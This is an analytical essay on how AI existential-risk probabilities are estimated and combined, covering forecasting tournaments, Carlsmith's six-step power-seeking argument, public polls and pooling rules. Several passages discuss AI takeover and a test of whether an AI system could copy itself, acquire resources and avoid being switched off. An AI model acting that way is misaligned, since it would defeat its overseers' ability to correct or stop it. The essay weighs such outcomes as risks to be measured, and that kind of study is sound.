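Four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuading others, had little effect. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as ideal reasoners would, but less so if people look for evidence that supports their existing views, especially when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was about the long run.

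The extreme long-run forecasts are weaker evidence than they may seem, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI around 2050 would also make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The misjudgement of other people's views is harder to explain this way, and it fits a remark by one participant, Peter McCluskey, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people still considered recent AI progress hype.

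Recruitment probably contributed as well. Commenters on the announcement noted that, according to the full report, about 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common topic. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk. Several participants also blamed the format, describing hurried notes, waits of a week or more for replies, and teams of mostly anonymous usernames. One had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements.

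People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war too. Karger suggests in the interview that some of the disagreement may come from people's general views of how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone would do little to change.

### A smaller group with more time

FRI tried to remove some of these obstacles in the 2023 experiment that brought eleven worried participants together with eleven sceptics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the full account. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the tournament. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the organisers expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the worried participants. The organisers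 chose the two groups because they disagreed, so the results can't show how common either view is.

The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the opposing view. By the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments much as the other group did, so misunderstanding can't explain most of the disagreement.

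The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. This small convergence was partly due to outside events. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three cited the response of governments and the public after the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. By the end, the most worried sceptic was at 2% and the least worried member of the other group at 2.4%, so the groups didn't overlap. An upper bound of 7% is above every sceptic's final estimate but only about a third of the worried group's median.

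The study counted only extinction and "unrecoverable collapse" as existential catastrophes. It defined collapse as the population staying below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. As in the tournament, a future in which humanity prospered but had permanently lost control would not count. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think an AI takeover was more likely to leave people alive. That change of mind might have made little difference under Carlsmith's wider definition.

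Participants also looked for cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the long run. They and the organisers came up with about 250 ideas and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues paired sceptics with worried participants and calculated that learning the answer would, on average, shrink the median pair's disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

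Some of this stubbornness follows from arithmetic. A consistent forecaster's current estimate must equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. A sceptic at 0.1% can therefore see at most a 10% chance of learning something that would raise their estimate to 1% or more, because a higher chance would push the average above 0.1%. Sceptics can still change their estimates a lot when something surprises them. According to Karger, they gave the METR finding about a 1% chance but said it would raise their median tenfold, to 1%.

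Both groups thought powerful AI very likely by 2100, but they disagreed about how soon it would become far more capable than humans in every domain, how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how well society would respond and how hard it would be to kill everyone. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. Sceptics were also much less willing to trust long theoretical arguments without real examples. The difficulty of killing the last survivors explains only a small part of the gap, because when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were still 32% for the worried group and 1% for the sceptics.

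The label "sceptic" can mislead funders. One member of the sceptical group wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill most of humanity. A 25-fold difference does matter when comparing AI with other uses of money, but these participants' low estimates were not a case for doing nothing.

### What short-run accuracy can show

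By 2025, events had settled some of the tournament's nearer questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, scored 38 of the 172. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, as the probabilities they gave to four outcomes show:

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
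| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave all four results a higher probability than the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios between the two columns, and the whole set would be about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. But they are far from independent, because general progress in language models helped to produce all four. A safer estimate is a factor of two to four, which is roughly the experts' advantage on any single question. Even so, the table gives some reason to trust the experts more on the speed of AI development.

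Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy, carbon capture and weapons, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. FRI found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk, so the scores aren't evidence for either side of the argument about extinction.

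A person could foresee every benchmark result and still be wrong about whether advanced AI will have dangerous goals or whether governments will control it. But a forecaster who was surprised by fast progress has a reason to bring forward the date at which AI might become dangerous. That could considerably raise their estimate of the risk by 2100 if they were optimistic mainly because they thought AI would take centuries to become powerful. It should change the estimate much less if they expected powerful AI soon but thought people would manage it well.

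Experience with other forecasts offers limited help. Rosenberg and colleagues note that most evidence on forecasting skill comes from political questions that close within two years. In one large project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. In another study, experts' 25-year forecasts beat simple extrapolation on some questions but were much less accurate than their short-term forecasts. Karger adds that most research concerns events with a probability between 20% and 80%, so there is little evidence on whether anyone can tell a 0.1% risk from a 1% risk. The wording of the question may matter a great deal for such small probabilities. In FRI's separate survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered the estimates about a millionfold.

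More of the tournament's questions will close in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%. If he has, that would be further evidence that the superforecasters underestimated how fast AI would develop, but it wouldn't settle what AGI would do.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI makes it easier to see which beliefs matter. He considered AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. He split the risk into steps and gave each one a probability, assuming all the earlier steps had happened. Multiplying these probabilities gives his original estimate for 2070.

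| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, for example more than $1 trillion | 65% | 13.5% |
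| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's first four steps multiply to a 13.5% chance of an extremely costly AI failure. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity would stop such a failure from growing into permanent disempowerment, and puts the chance that it wouldn't at 40% in the fifth step. Someone who agrees with him about the technology but has less faith in that recovery might raise the 40% to 80%, which would double the final estimate to 10.3%.

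Several small changes can have the same effect. Raising each of the first five probabilities by about 15% of its value gives 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, and the product becomes about 10%. Lowering them by a similar proportion, to 57%, 70%, 35%, 57% and 35%, gives about 2.6%. No step moves more than 12 percentage points from its original value, yet the final estimates differ almost fourfold. Because 7% lies between them, anyone using it as an upper bound would need to know the probability of each step far more precisely than Carlsmith claimed to. His own later estimate, more than 10%, is above that bound.

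### Whether long chains make the risk look small

Critics of this method object that adding steps lowers the final estimate. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to about 11%, and twenty to about 1%. People are reluctant to give a step 99%, so an author who divides an argument finely enough can make almost any conclusion look improbable. People also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have happened. If companies had already deployed AI systems that were seeking power and doing enormous damage, many ordinary assumptions about human control would have failed too. A reader who judges the next step by today's conditions will probably give it too low a probability.

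A defender of the method can reply that a story with many necessary parts is less probable than any one of them. Several sceptics in the FRI experiment made this their main argument, saying that extinction would require a long series of things to go wrong in a short time. The arithmetic is sound provided that each probability takes the earlier steps into account and every step is necessary. An author can check for the bias by asking for the final probability directly and comparing the answer with the product. If the two differ, the author needs to reconsider at least one of the judgements.

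Carlsmith's 5% estimate shows little sign of the bias when compared with direct estimates. It is higher than the AI experts' 3% for extinction and equal to the median among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed, most of whom presumably didn't multiply a chain of probabilities. The superforecasters also gave direct estimates, and theirs were far lower. These groups considered different outcomes and dates, so the comparison can't rule out the bias, but multiplication doesn't seem to be the main reason some estimates are low.

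### Adding up the ways to survive

An estimate can also start from the ways humanity might survive, sometimes called survival stories. AI progress might stall, or governments might prevent companies from building the most dangerous systems. The systems might have harmless goals, or people might notice harmful ones in time and switch the systems off. Catastrophe follows only if none of these happens. Some of the worried participants in the FRI experiment argued this way, replying to the sceptics that survival, too, requires many things to go right.

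Suppose there are four ways to survive, and each has the same probability of working if the ones before it have failed. If that probability is 50%, the chance that all four fail is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. At 20% it is 41%, and at 10% it is 66%. In this simplified model, someone who accepts a 7% upper bound on the risk must think each way has at least about a 49% chance of working, including the last one after the other three have failed.

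The result is as sensitive to the author's choices as Carlsmith's is. Leaving a survival story off the list makes the risk look too high, while Carlsmith's figure is too low as an estimate of total AI risk because his chain leaves out misuse and war. Reluctance to give extreme probabilities can also make a long chain of failures look too unlikely, and can make each survival story look more likely than the evidence warrants.

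Carlsmith's numbers give the same answer in either direction. Each step that fails to happen is a survival story, and its share of the total is the probability of getting that far multiplied by the probability of stopping there. From the first step to the last, the shares are

35% + 13% + 31.2% + 7.3% + 8.1% + 0.3% = 94.9%,

which leaves the same 5.1% for catastrophe. Written this way, the calculation shows how much of the optimism depends on the date. More than a third of the chance of survival comes from futures in which the relevant systems are not feasible by 2070, and many of those futures would face the same danger later. A funder concerned with humanity's whole future should treat that 35% partly as a delay.

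### Choosing a comparison from the past

Forecasters can start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble AI catastrophe, and ask how often the outcome occurred, instead of breaking the catastrophe into steps. But AI belongs to many classes at once. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Worried participants started from the arrival of more intelligent species, noting that the spread of humans had often led to the extinction of large mammals. One worried participant, summarising the sceptics' case, described another class, that of long chains of reasoning without direct evidence, which are often wrong.

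Each comparison leaves out something important. Slow change is a good guide in most years, and FRI's scoring showed how well a forecast of no change can perform, but that forecast would have missed the first use of a nuclear weapon. The comparison with extinct mammals includes cases of a cleverer species displacing others, but those mammals didn't design humans, test them or decide where to deploy them. The poor record of earlier theoretical predictions is a reason to discount new ones, but not to treat their probability as zero.

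No reference class fits well, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each, and the most alarming class can dominate the estimate even when its weight is small. Suppose comparing AI to slow change gives a risk of 0.1%, and comparing it to the arrival of a more intelligent species gives 50%. Giving the second comparison a weight of 1% produces an estimate of about 0.6%, and a weight of 10% produces about 5%. The estimate stays at or below 7% only if that weight is no more than about 14%.

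## What the public thinks, and how its uncertainty differs from that of experts

Most people have never tried to estimate the chance that AI will destroy humanity, and pollsters usually ask only how worried they are. A few researchers have asked for a probability, and fewer still have asked how sure people are of their answer. These questions measure different things. Because so much is at stake, someone who puts the risk at 1% may be more worried than someone who puts it at 20% but hardly thinks about it, and either of them may have picked the number on the spot.

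### How many people worry

The polling company YouGov has asked Americans several times how concerned they are, if at all, about the possibility that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". When YouGov (2026) polled 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April, 18% were very concerned, 27% somewhat concerned, 22% not very concerned, 16% not at all concerned and 18% not sure. In total, 45% of respondents were concerned, or a little over half of those who gave a view, so whether a majority is concerned depends on whether the unsure are counted.

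YouGov ran the first large poll in the series in 2023, surveying 20,810 adults. MarketingProfs, a trade publication, reported the late 2024 result, and YouGov (2025) reported the two 2025 results.

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

The recent polls each have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so a change between two of them must exceed about five and a half points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The nine-point rise since late 2024 is large enough, but the two-point rise since June 2025 isn't. Concern in spring 2026 was about the same as in 2023. The margin also leaves out any error from YouGov's sampling method, which surveys people who have signed up to take surveys and then weights their answers to match the population.

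Two other polling organisations found widespread unease about AI in 2026, but their results are about AI in general rather than extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) covers how people feel about the growing use of AI in daily life, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports more concern than excitement, with seven in ten people expecting AI to cut jobs. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll, 81% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misleading deepfakes and 76% about AI replacing human jobs, compared with 45% who were concerned about the end of the human race.

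Fewer people bring up AI when the question doesn't mention it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that asked about 1,500 British adults an open question about risks in 2024, cites an earlier survey in which about 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI in their own words. Similarly, 3.4% of the AI researchers surveyed at University College London named existential risk as their greatest worry. Open questions measure what comes to mind first, so they miss people who would take the danger seriously if reminded of it. YouGov's question mentions the danger, so it counts these people and probably also some who had never thought about it before.

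### AI compared with nuclear war and climate change

The psychologist Mandel (2023) concluded that experts and the public both see AI as the greatest threat to humanity. His preprint, *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception*, is based on existing forecasts and surveys.

Some of his figures come from Metaculus, whose users estimated the probability that, if a global catastrophe occurred, each of several dangers would be the cause. On 20 July 2023, they gave AI 41%, nuclear war 33%, biotechnology 27%, human-made climate change or geoengineering 5%, and nanotechnology 3%. These add up to 109%, even without asteroids or natural pandemics. Different numbers of people answered each question, so each forecaster may have been consistent, but the total is a reason not to read much into the eight-point gap between AI and nuclear war. Metaculus users are also hobby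 forecasters, not a sample of the public.

Mandel's claim that people consider AI the greatest danger is better supported for experts than for the public. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while nuclear specialists put the chance from nuclear technology at 0.55%. Superforecasters, who rated both dangers, also ranked AI first. For the public, Mandel relies on a survey of 912 college graduates that ran alongside the tournament. Their median estimate for extinction from AI was 2%, which doesn't by itself show that they considered AI the greatest danger, and in the tournament's data their median for nuclear war was also 2%.

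But when polls let people compare threats, AI ranks below several others. In 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction concerned more Americans than AI did. YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens in August 2025 to choose up to three causes of human extinction they thought most likely, and 55% chose nuclear war, 34% climate change and 26% a pandemic. When Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 to pick the single likeliest cause, 42% picked nuclear war and only 4% picked AI. Experts, by contrast, tend to rank AI above nuclear war as a cause of extinction.

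### Two per cent, or one in 30 million

The 912 graduates are the best available source for the probabilities that ordinary people give, because they answered some of the same questions as the tournament's experts and superforecasters. But they aren't typical of the public, since all had finished college. They were also largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%.

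FRI then questioned people from the same sample in a different way. It showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each danger. The last two rows below give the medians from the tournament, where participants answered in percentages. The experts' AI figure comes from AI specialists, and their figure for all causes comes from specialists in each field.

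| Who answered, and how | Extinction from AI by 2100 | Extinction from any cause by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates, in percentages | 2% | 5% |
| Graduates, in odds | 1 in 30 million | 1 in 15 million |
| Superforecasters, in percentages | 0.38% | 1% |
| Experts, in percentages | 3% | 6% |

The graduates put the chance of extinction from AI at 2% when they answered in percentages and at 1 in 30 million when they answered in odds, a 600,000-fold difference. The lower estimate makes extinction about a third as likely as a random newborn becoming president. With eight billion people alive, the expected loss is 160 million lives at the higher estimate and about 270 at the lower. A government that based its spending on the higher estimate would treat AI as an emergency, but it would rank AI below many kinds of household accident if it used the lower one.

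FRI changed the unit and the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the drop. People who fill in a percentage usually write a whole number, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, which is already a large chance of extinction. The examples may have shown respondents that very small answers were acceptable, or may have lowered their answers towards the odds given for the lightning strike and the future president. Commenters on FRI's announcement suggested separating these effects by showing one group the rare events as percentages, with lightning at 0.0003%, and having another group answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five.

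Part of the explanation may be that people generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%", according to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023). Someone who believes that extinction is possible but very unlikely would then need a large X to make the odds sound as small as they meant. But the finding concerns numbers that people read, not numbers that they produce, and the effect would have to be enormous to explain a 600,000-fold difference by itself.

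Neither answer is clearly what the graduates believed. Many may have thought only that extinction was very unlikely, then picked a number that sounded right in the format they were given. Their view of AI relative to other dangers changed much less between formats. Their median for AI was 40% of their median for all causes when they answered in percentages and 50% when they answered in odds. The ratio was 38% for superforecasters and 50% for experts. These ratios are rough, because medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for all causes. But people still seem to have a steadier sense of how AI compares with other dangers than of how large any of the dangers is.

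The public's answers provide little support for the 7% upper bound because the size of their estimates depends heavily on how they are asked to express them. The graduates' median was within a factor of four of the bound when they answered in percentages, but about two million times smaller than the bound when they answered in odds.

It is unclear whether the experts' figures would fall in the same way. An FRI employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a far smaller effect could matter. If switching to odds lowered the AI experts' median of 3% by a factor of a thousand, it would become about 1 in 33,000.

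Effects of this kind also occur among AI researchers. In 2023, their forecasts of when AI would overtake people depended on whether AI Impacts gave them years and asked for probabilities, or gave them probabilities and asked for years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the same effect on every forecasting question in the first AI Impacts survey and in its pilot studies. The team averaged the two versions, which is reasonable but can't show which came closer to what the researchers believed.

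### When a round number means "I don't know"

A person with no view on the chance of extinction can tell YouGov that they are not sure. If a survey asks for a percentage, they must give a number or leave the answer blank. An answer of 50% is tempting because "fifty-fifty" is a common way of saying that nobody knows. An answer of 5% can serve a similar purpose for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but doesn't want to rule it out, and few people would consider 4% or 6% instead.

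These answers distort a group's results in different ways. Suppose 80 of 100 people have a view and their estimates average 5%, while the other 20 have no idea and write 50%. The mean is then

0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 50 = 14%,

nearly three times the average among people who have a view. The median would barely move. If the 20 people without a view write 5% instead, both figures stay close to 5%, and the group looks more certain than it is. The invented share of 20% is not far from the 18% who told YouGov that they were not sure.

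The AI Impacts results hint at the second pattern, because the researchers' median was 5% in different years and with or without a 100-year limit. We'd expect this if many people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't exclude it". Rounding would look much the same, though, so we can't tell from the numbers alone how many respondents had no view.

Explaining the scale first should stop some people from answering 50% when they mean "I don't know". *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports a survey of AI researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, includes an explanation that 50% means the event is as likely as not and 0% means it is certain never to happen. But an explanation can't give people a view if they have none. It would help more to ask those who answered 50% whether they meant an even chance or had no idea.

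Another check is to ask the same people again later. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of a randomly recruited panel of American adults, in February and March and again in June and July, with 1,241 people taking part in both. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Individual answers changed much more. The correlation between first and second answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to the others. If nobody's real opinion had changed in the four months, about a third of the variation in answers would be noise.

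That question is much easier than estimating the probability of extinction, and it offered a few broad categories instead of a scale from 0 to 100. Answers about extinction, which the Annenberg surveys didn't cover, are probably less stable. A group's overall result can stay the same for years while many members change their answers in opposite directions, so a steady median is weak evidence of settled views.

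### A Harvard audience before and after a talk

The March 2026 survey at Harvard is unusual because it asked people how likely the danger was, how confident they were in that estimate, and how much priority the danger deserved, before and after they heard the arguments. About 180 people attended the event, and 89 completed both surveys. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimate of extinction or similar disempowerment among those 89 rose from 50% to 70%.

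The rise in the median from 50% to 70% overstates the change. Attendees chose from seven ranges, and these medians are the midpoints of 40–60% and 60–80%. A few people moving across the 60% boundary can raise the median by 20 points. The mean rose by only about six points, to 56.9%. Fifty-four people stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

The high starting point isn't much evidence of what the public thinks either, because these people had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The survey instructions were also to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Someone who expected governments to step in could consistently put the risk at 50% on that assumption and at 10% overall. The middle range on the list was labelled "roughly a coin flip", which may have attracted people who didn't know.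 Before the event, only 17% of the 89 were very or completely confident in their answers.

Nate Soares, one of the survey's two authors, was also the speaker. He co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The other author, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin, moderated the conversation and raised counterarguments, including that systems trained on human writing may be easier to align with human values. The survey was anonymous, but people who have just listened to a speaker for an hour may still feel some pressure to agree with him. Without a comparison group or a later survey, the results can't show how much of the change came from this pressure rather than persuasion, or how long the change lasted.

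Before the event, attendees gave similar estimates regardless of how much they knew about the subject. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates after the event and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates and none raised them. The newcomers' confidence also rose most. Ten experts are too few to show that experts became less worried, but the pattern suggests that the estimates of people new to the subject change easily.

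Answers to the survey's question about priorities vary widely by audience. Before the talk, 93% of the 89 respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters that used the same wording, 70% agreed, and among 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024, about 40% did. The surveys took place up to three years apart, which may explain some of the difference, but the undergraduates and the people at the talk answered very differently even though they belonged to overlapping communities.

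### Where the public and the experts differ

When the public and the experts answer the same question in the same format, their medians are close. The graduates' median for extinction from AI was 2%, the same as that of the tournament's experts in other fields. The AI experts' median was one point higher, but there were too few of them for that gap to mean much. Among these groups, only the superforecasters differed clearly from the rest. The higher medians from AI Impacts and the Harvard audience come from different questions, and the Harvard audience was also an unusual group.

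Experts disagree with one another at least as much as the public might be expected to. Mandel notes that the middle half of estimates for extinction from AI covered a wider range among AI experts than among superforecasters or experts in other fields. That comparison uses percentage points, which give most weight to the high estimates. Measured by ratios, the superforecasters also disagreed widely, with their highest estimate about 100 billion times their lowest above zero.

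A clearer difference is how many people say they don't know. In another poll, YouGov asked about the chance that any technology would end the human race. Among Americans, 41% were concerned, 45% were not, and about 14% were unsure. Among people who had worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned, 51% were not, and about 6% were unsure. Of those with an opinion, 48% of the general public and 46% of the technology workers were concerned. Working in technology doesn't make someone an expert on AI risk, but it seems to be associated much more with whether people have an opinion than with which opinion they have. In summer 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found a similar pattern in views of AI's effect on the country, with 15% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users.

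Experts' estimates also appear more stable. Few people in the tournament changed their minds over four months of argument, and eight of the ten self-described experts at Harvard stayed in the same range after the talk, compared with six of the 15 people who knew only a little. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers, so the difference is one of degree. Stable estimates also aren't necessarily accurate. A better test would ask experts and members of the public the same question twice, some months apart, once in percentages and once in odds.

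On present evidence, the public's estimate of 2% is close to the experts' 3%, but the public's estimate depends far more on how the question is asked. A funder shouldn't treat the agreement as independent confirmation that the risk is about 2% or 3%. Some of the agreement may come from people in both groups choosing among the few small round numbers that are convenient on a percentage scale.

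## How many estimates become one number

A funder with many estimates of AI risk usually has to reduce them to one before comparing AI safety with anything else. The method for doing this, known as a pooling rule, can affect the result as much as the estimates do. Suppose five people put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5%, and the mean is

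(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 50) / 5 = 13.2%.

A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, gives about 3.5%. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, or p / (1 − p). To pool n people's estimates, multiply their odds, take the nth root and turn the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), and then p = o / (1 + o).

The geometric mean of the odds is the fifth root, about 0.0358, which converts to a probability of 0.0358 / 1.0358, or about 3.5%. Someone who thought the risk couldn't exceed 7% could accept the median or the geometric mean of odds but would have to reject the mean.

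The rules also respond differently when one person changes their answer.

| | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |
| Highest answer rises from 50% to 90% | 5% | 21.2% | 5.3% |

The median doesn't move in either case, because a few extreme answers can't change it, whether they are careless or sincere. If the two most worried people both raised their estimates to 99%, the median would still be 5%. The geometric mean of odds is very sensitive to low answers, and a single zero makes the result zero. Some superforecasters in the 2022 persuasion tournament answered zero, so anyone who pools their forecasts this way first has to replace the zeros with a small number of their own choosing.

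### The case for the mean

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean because probabilities have to add up. Suppose one person puts 1% on extinction from AI and 9% on permanent disempowerment without extinction, while another puts 9% on extinction and 1% on disempowerment. Both put the total at 10%. Taking the geometric mean of odds for each outcome gives about 3.1% each, or 6.1% in total, but taking it for the two totals gives 10%. The mean gives 10% either way. A commenter suggested rescaling the results until they add up. The essay's author replied that the figure for one outcome would then depend on which other outcomes the survey covered.

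In *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, Dietrich and List (2014) review a theorem that generalises this argument. It assumes that the group's probability for an event depends only on the members' probabilities for that event, and that if all the members hold the same opinions, the group holds them too. When there are more than two possible outcomes, only a weighted or unweighted mean meets both conditions. The first condition stops an organiser from changing the group's estimate of extinction by adding a question about something else.

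The weights must be the same for every event. A funder might want to give AI specialists more weight on AI and nuclear specialists more weight on nuclear war, but Dietrich and List point out that the pooled probabilities may then not add up correctly. They also think the two conditions justify the mean only as a fair way to represent a group's opinions. If the aim is to make the best use of what the members know, they favour rules that multiply probabilities.

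### The case for the geometric mean of odds

One argument for multiplying, using the geometric mean of odds, is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after their estimates are combined. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 50%, and both then learn something that triples the odds. The geometric mean of odds gives 23% in either order. The arithmetic mean gives 39% if they first update to 2.9% and 75%, but 51% if we average first and then update. A defender of the arithmetic mean can answer that the evidence should also change how much we trust each person. The person who said 50% thought this evidence more likely to appear, and increasing that person's weight accordingly raises the 39% to 51%.

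The geometric mean of odds has also done slightly better on questions whose outcomes are known. In a comparison of about 850 Metaculus questions, its average squared error was 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced all three errors to between 0.116 and 0.122, so the weighting mattered more than the choice of method.

A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* offered an explanation for results like these, using a simulation in which forecasters all follow the same news but stop at different times. Those who follow it longest tend to know the most and have the most extreme forecasts, so a rule that gives extreme forecasts more influence does well. Disagreement about AI doesn't seem to work this way, since the worried participants and sceptics in the experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues spent eight weeks on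 the same arguments and remained far apart.

How much influence an extreme answer deserves depends on the reason for it. Another commenter imagined nine people who put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth who puts it at one in ten. The mean is about one in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, but the tenth person is wrong. A third commenter described the opposite case, in which ten people are asked how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine guess one in 100 million from the length of the sequence. The tenth looks the sequence up, finds it in every known variant of the virus that causes COVID-19, and says one in ten. The numbers are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the numbers will give the same result for both.

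### Four answers from one survey

*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates's entry to a 2022 essay contest run by the grant-maker FTX Future Fund, put the risk of a loss-of-control catastrophe at 1.6%. Bates recruited 42 people, mostly through online forums where AI risk is a common topic, and asked them for the probability of each step in a version of Carlsmith's argument. A computer then generated 5,000 artificial forecasts, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplying the answers together.

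More than half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, but about one in 20 was 50% or higher. Those few high forecasts have little effect on the geometric mean of odds but a large effect on the ordinary mean. In response to a commenter's question, Bates also calculated the result with each respondent's answers kept together.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each step's answer drawn at random from the respondents | 1.6% | 9.6% |
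| Each respondent's answers kept together | 2.3% | 17.3% |

The highest of these figures is almost 11 times the lowest, although all four come from the same 42 people. Mixing different people's answers lowers the result because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. Suppose one person gives 10% for each of six steps and another gives 99%. Multiplying each person's answers gives one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If each step's answer is instead drawn at random from either person, the average is 2.6%, because nearly every mixed forecast includes at least one of the optimist's answers.

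Bates found only modest correlations between respondents' answers and considered the random draws a reasonable approximation. The essay's more important claim is that no average is a good guide, because the risk is probably either very low or very high, and that funders should therefore pay to find out which. That is good advice if research can settle the question soon enough, but a funder who must decide before then still needs a single figure.

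### Why expected value calls for the mean

Elkin and Pettigrew (2025), in *Opinion Pooling*, write that no single strategy suits every occasion, and they treat pooling to get accurate beliefs and pooling to guide action as separate problems. A bet shows why the mean has a special role in guiding action. A coin toss decides whether you draw a ball from a bag with 1 red ball in 100 or from a bag with 49 in 100. The chance of drawing red is the mean, 25%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 9%. A bet that pays $80 for a red ball and costs $20 otherwise is worth $5 on average, but someone who relied on the 9% would turn it down.

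A grant works similarly. Suppose it would remove a fraction f of the risk, whatever the risk is, and that avoiding the catastrophe is worth V. If the true risk is p, the grant's benefit is f × p × V. A funder who thinks each of the five people in the first example is equally likely to be right should expect a benefit of

f × V × (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) / 5,

which is f × V times the mean.

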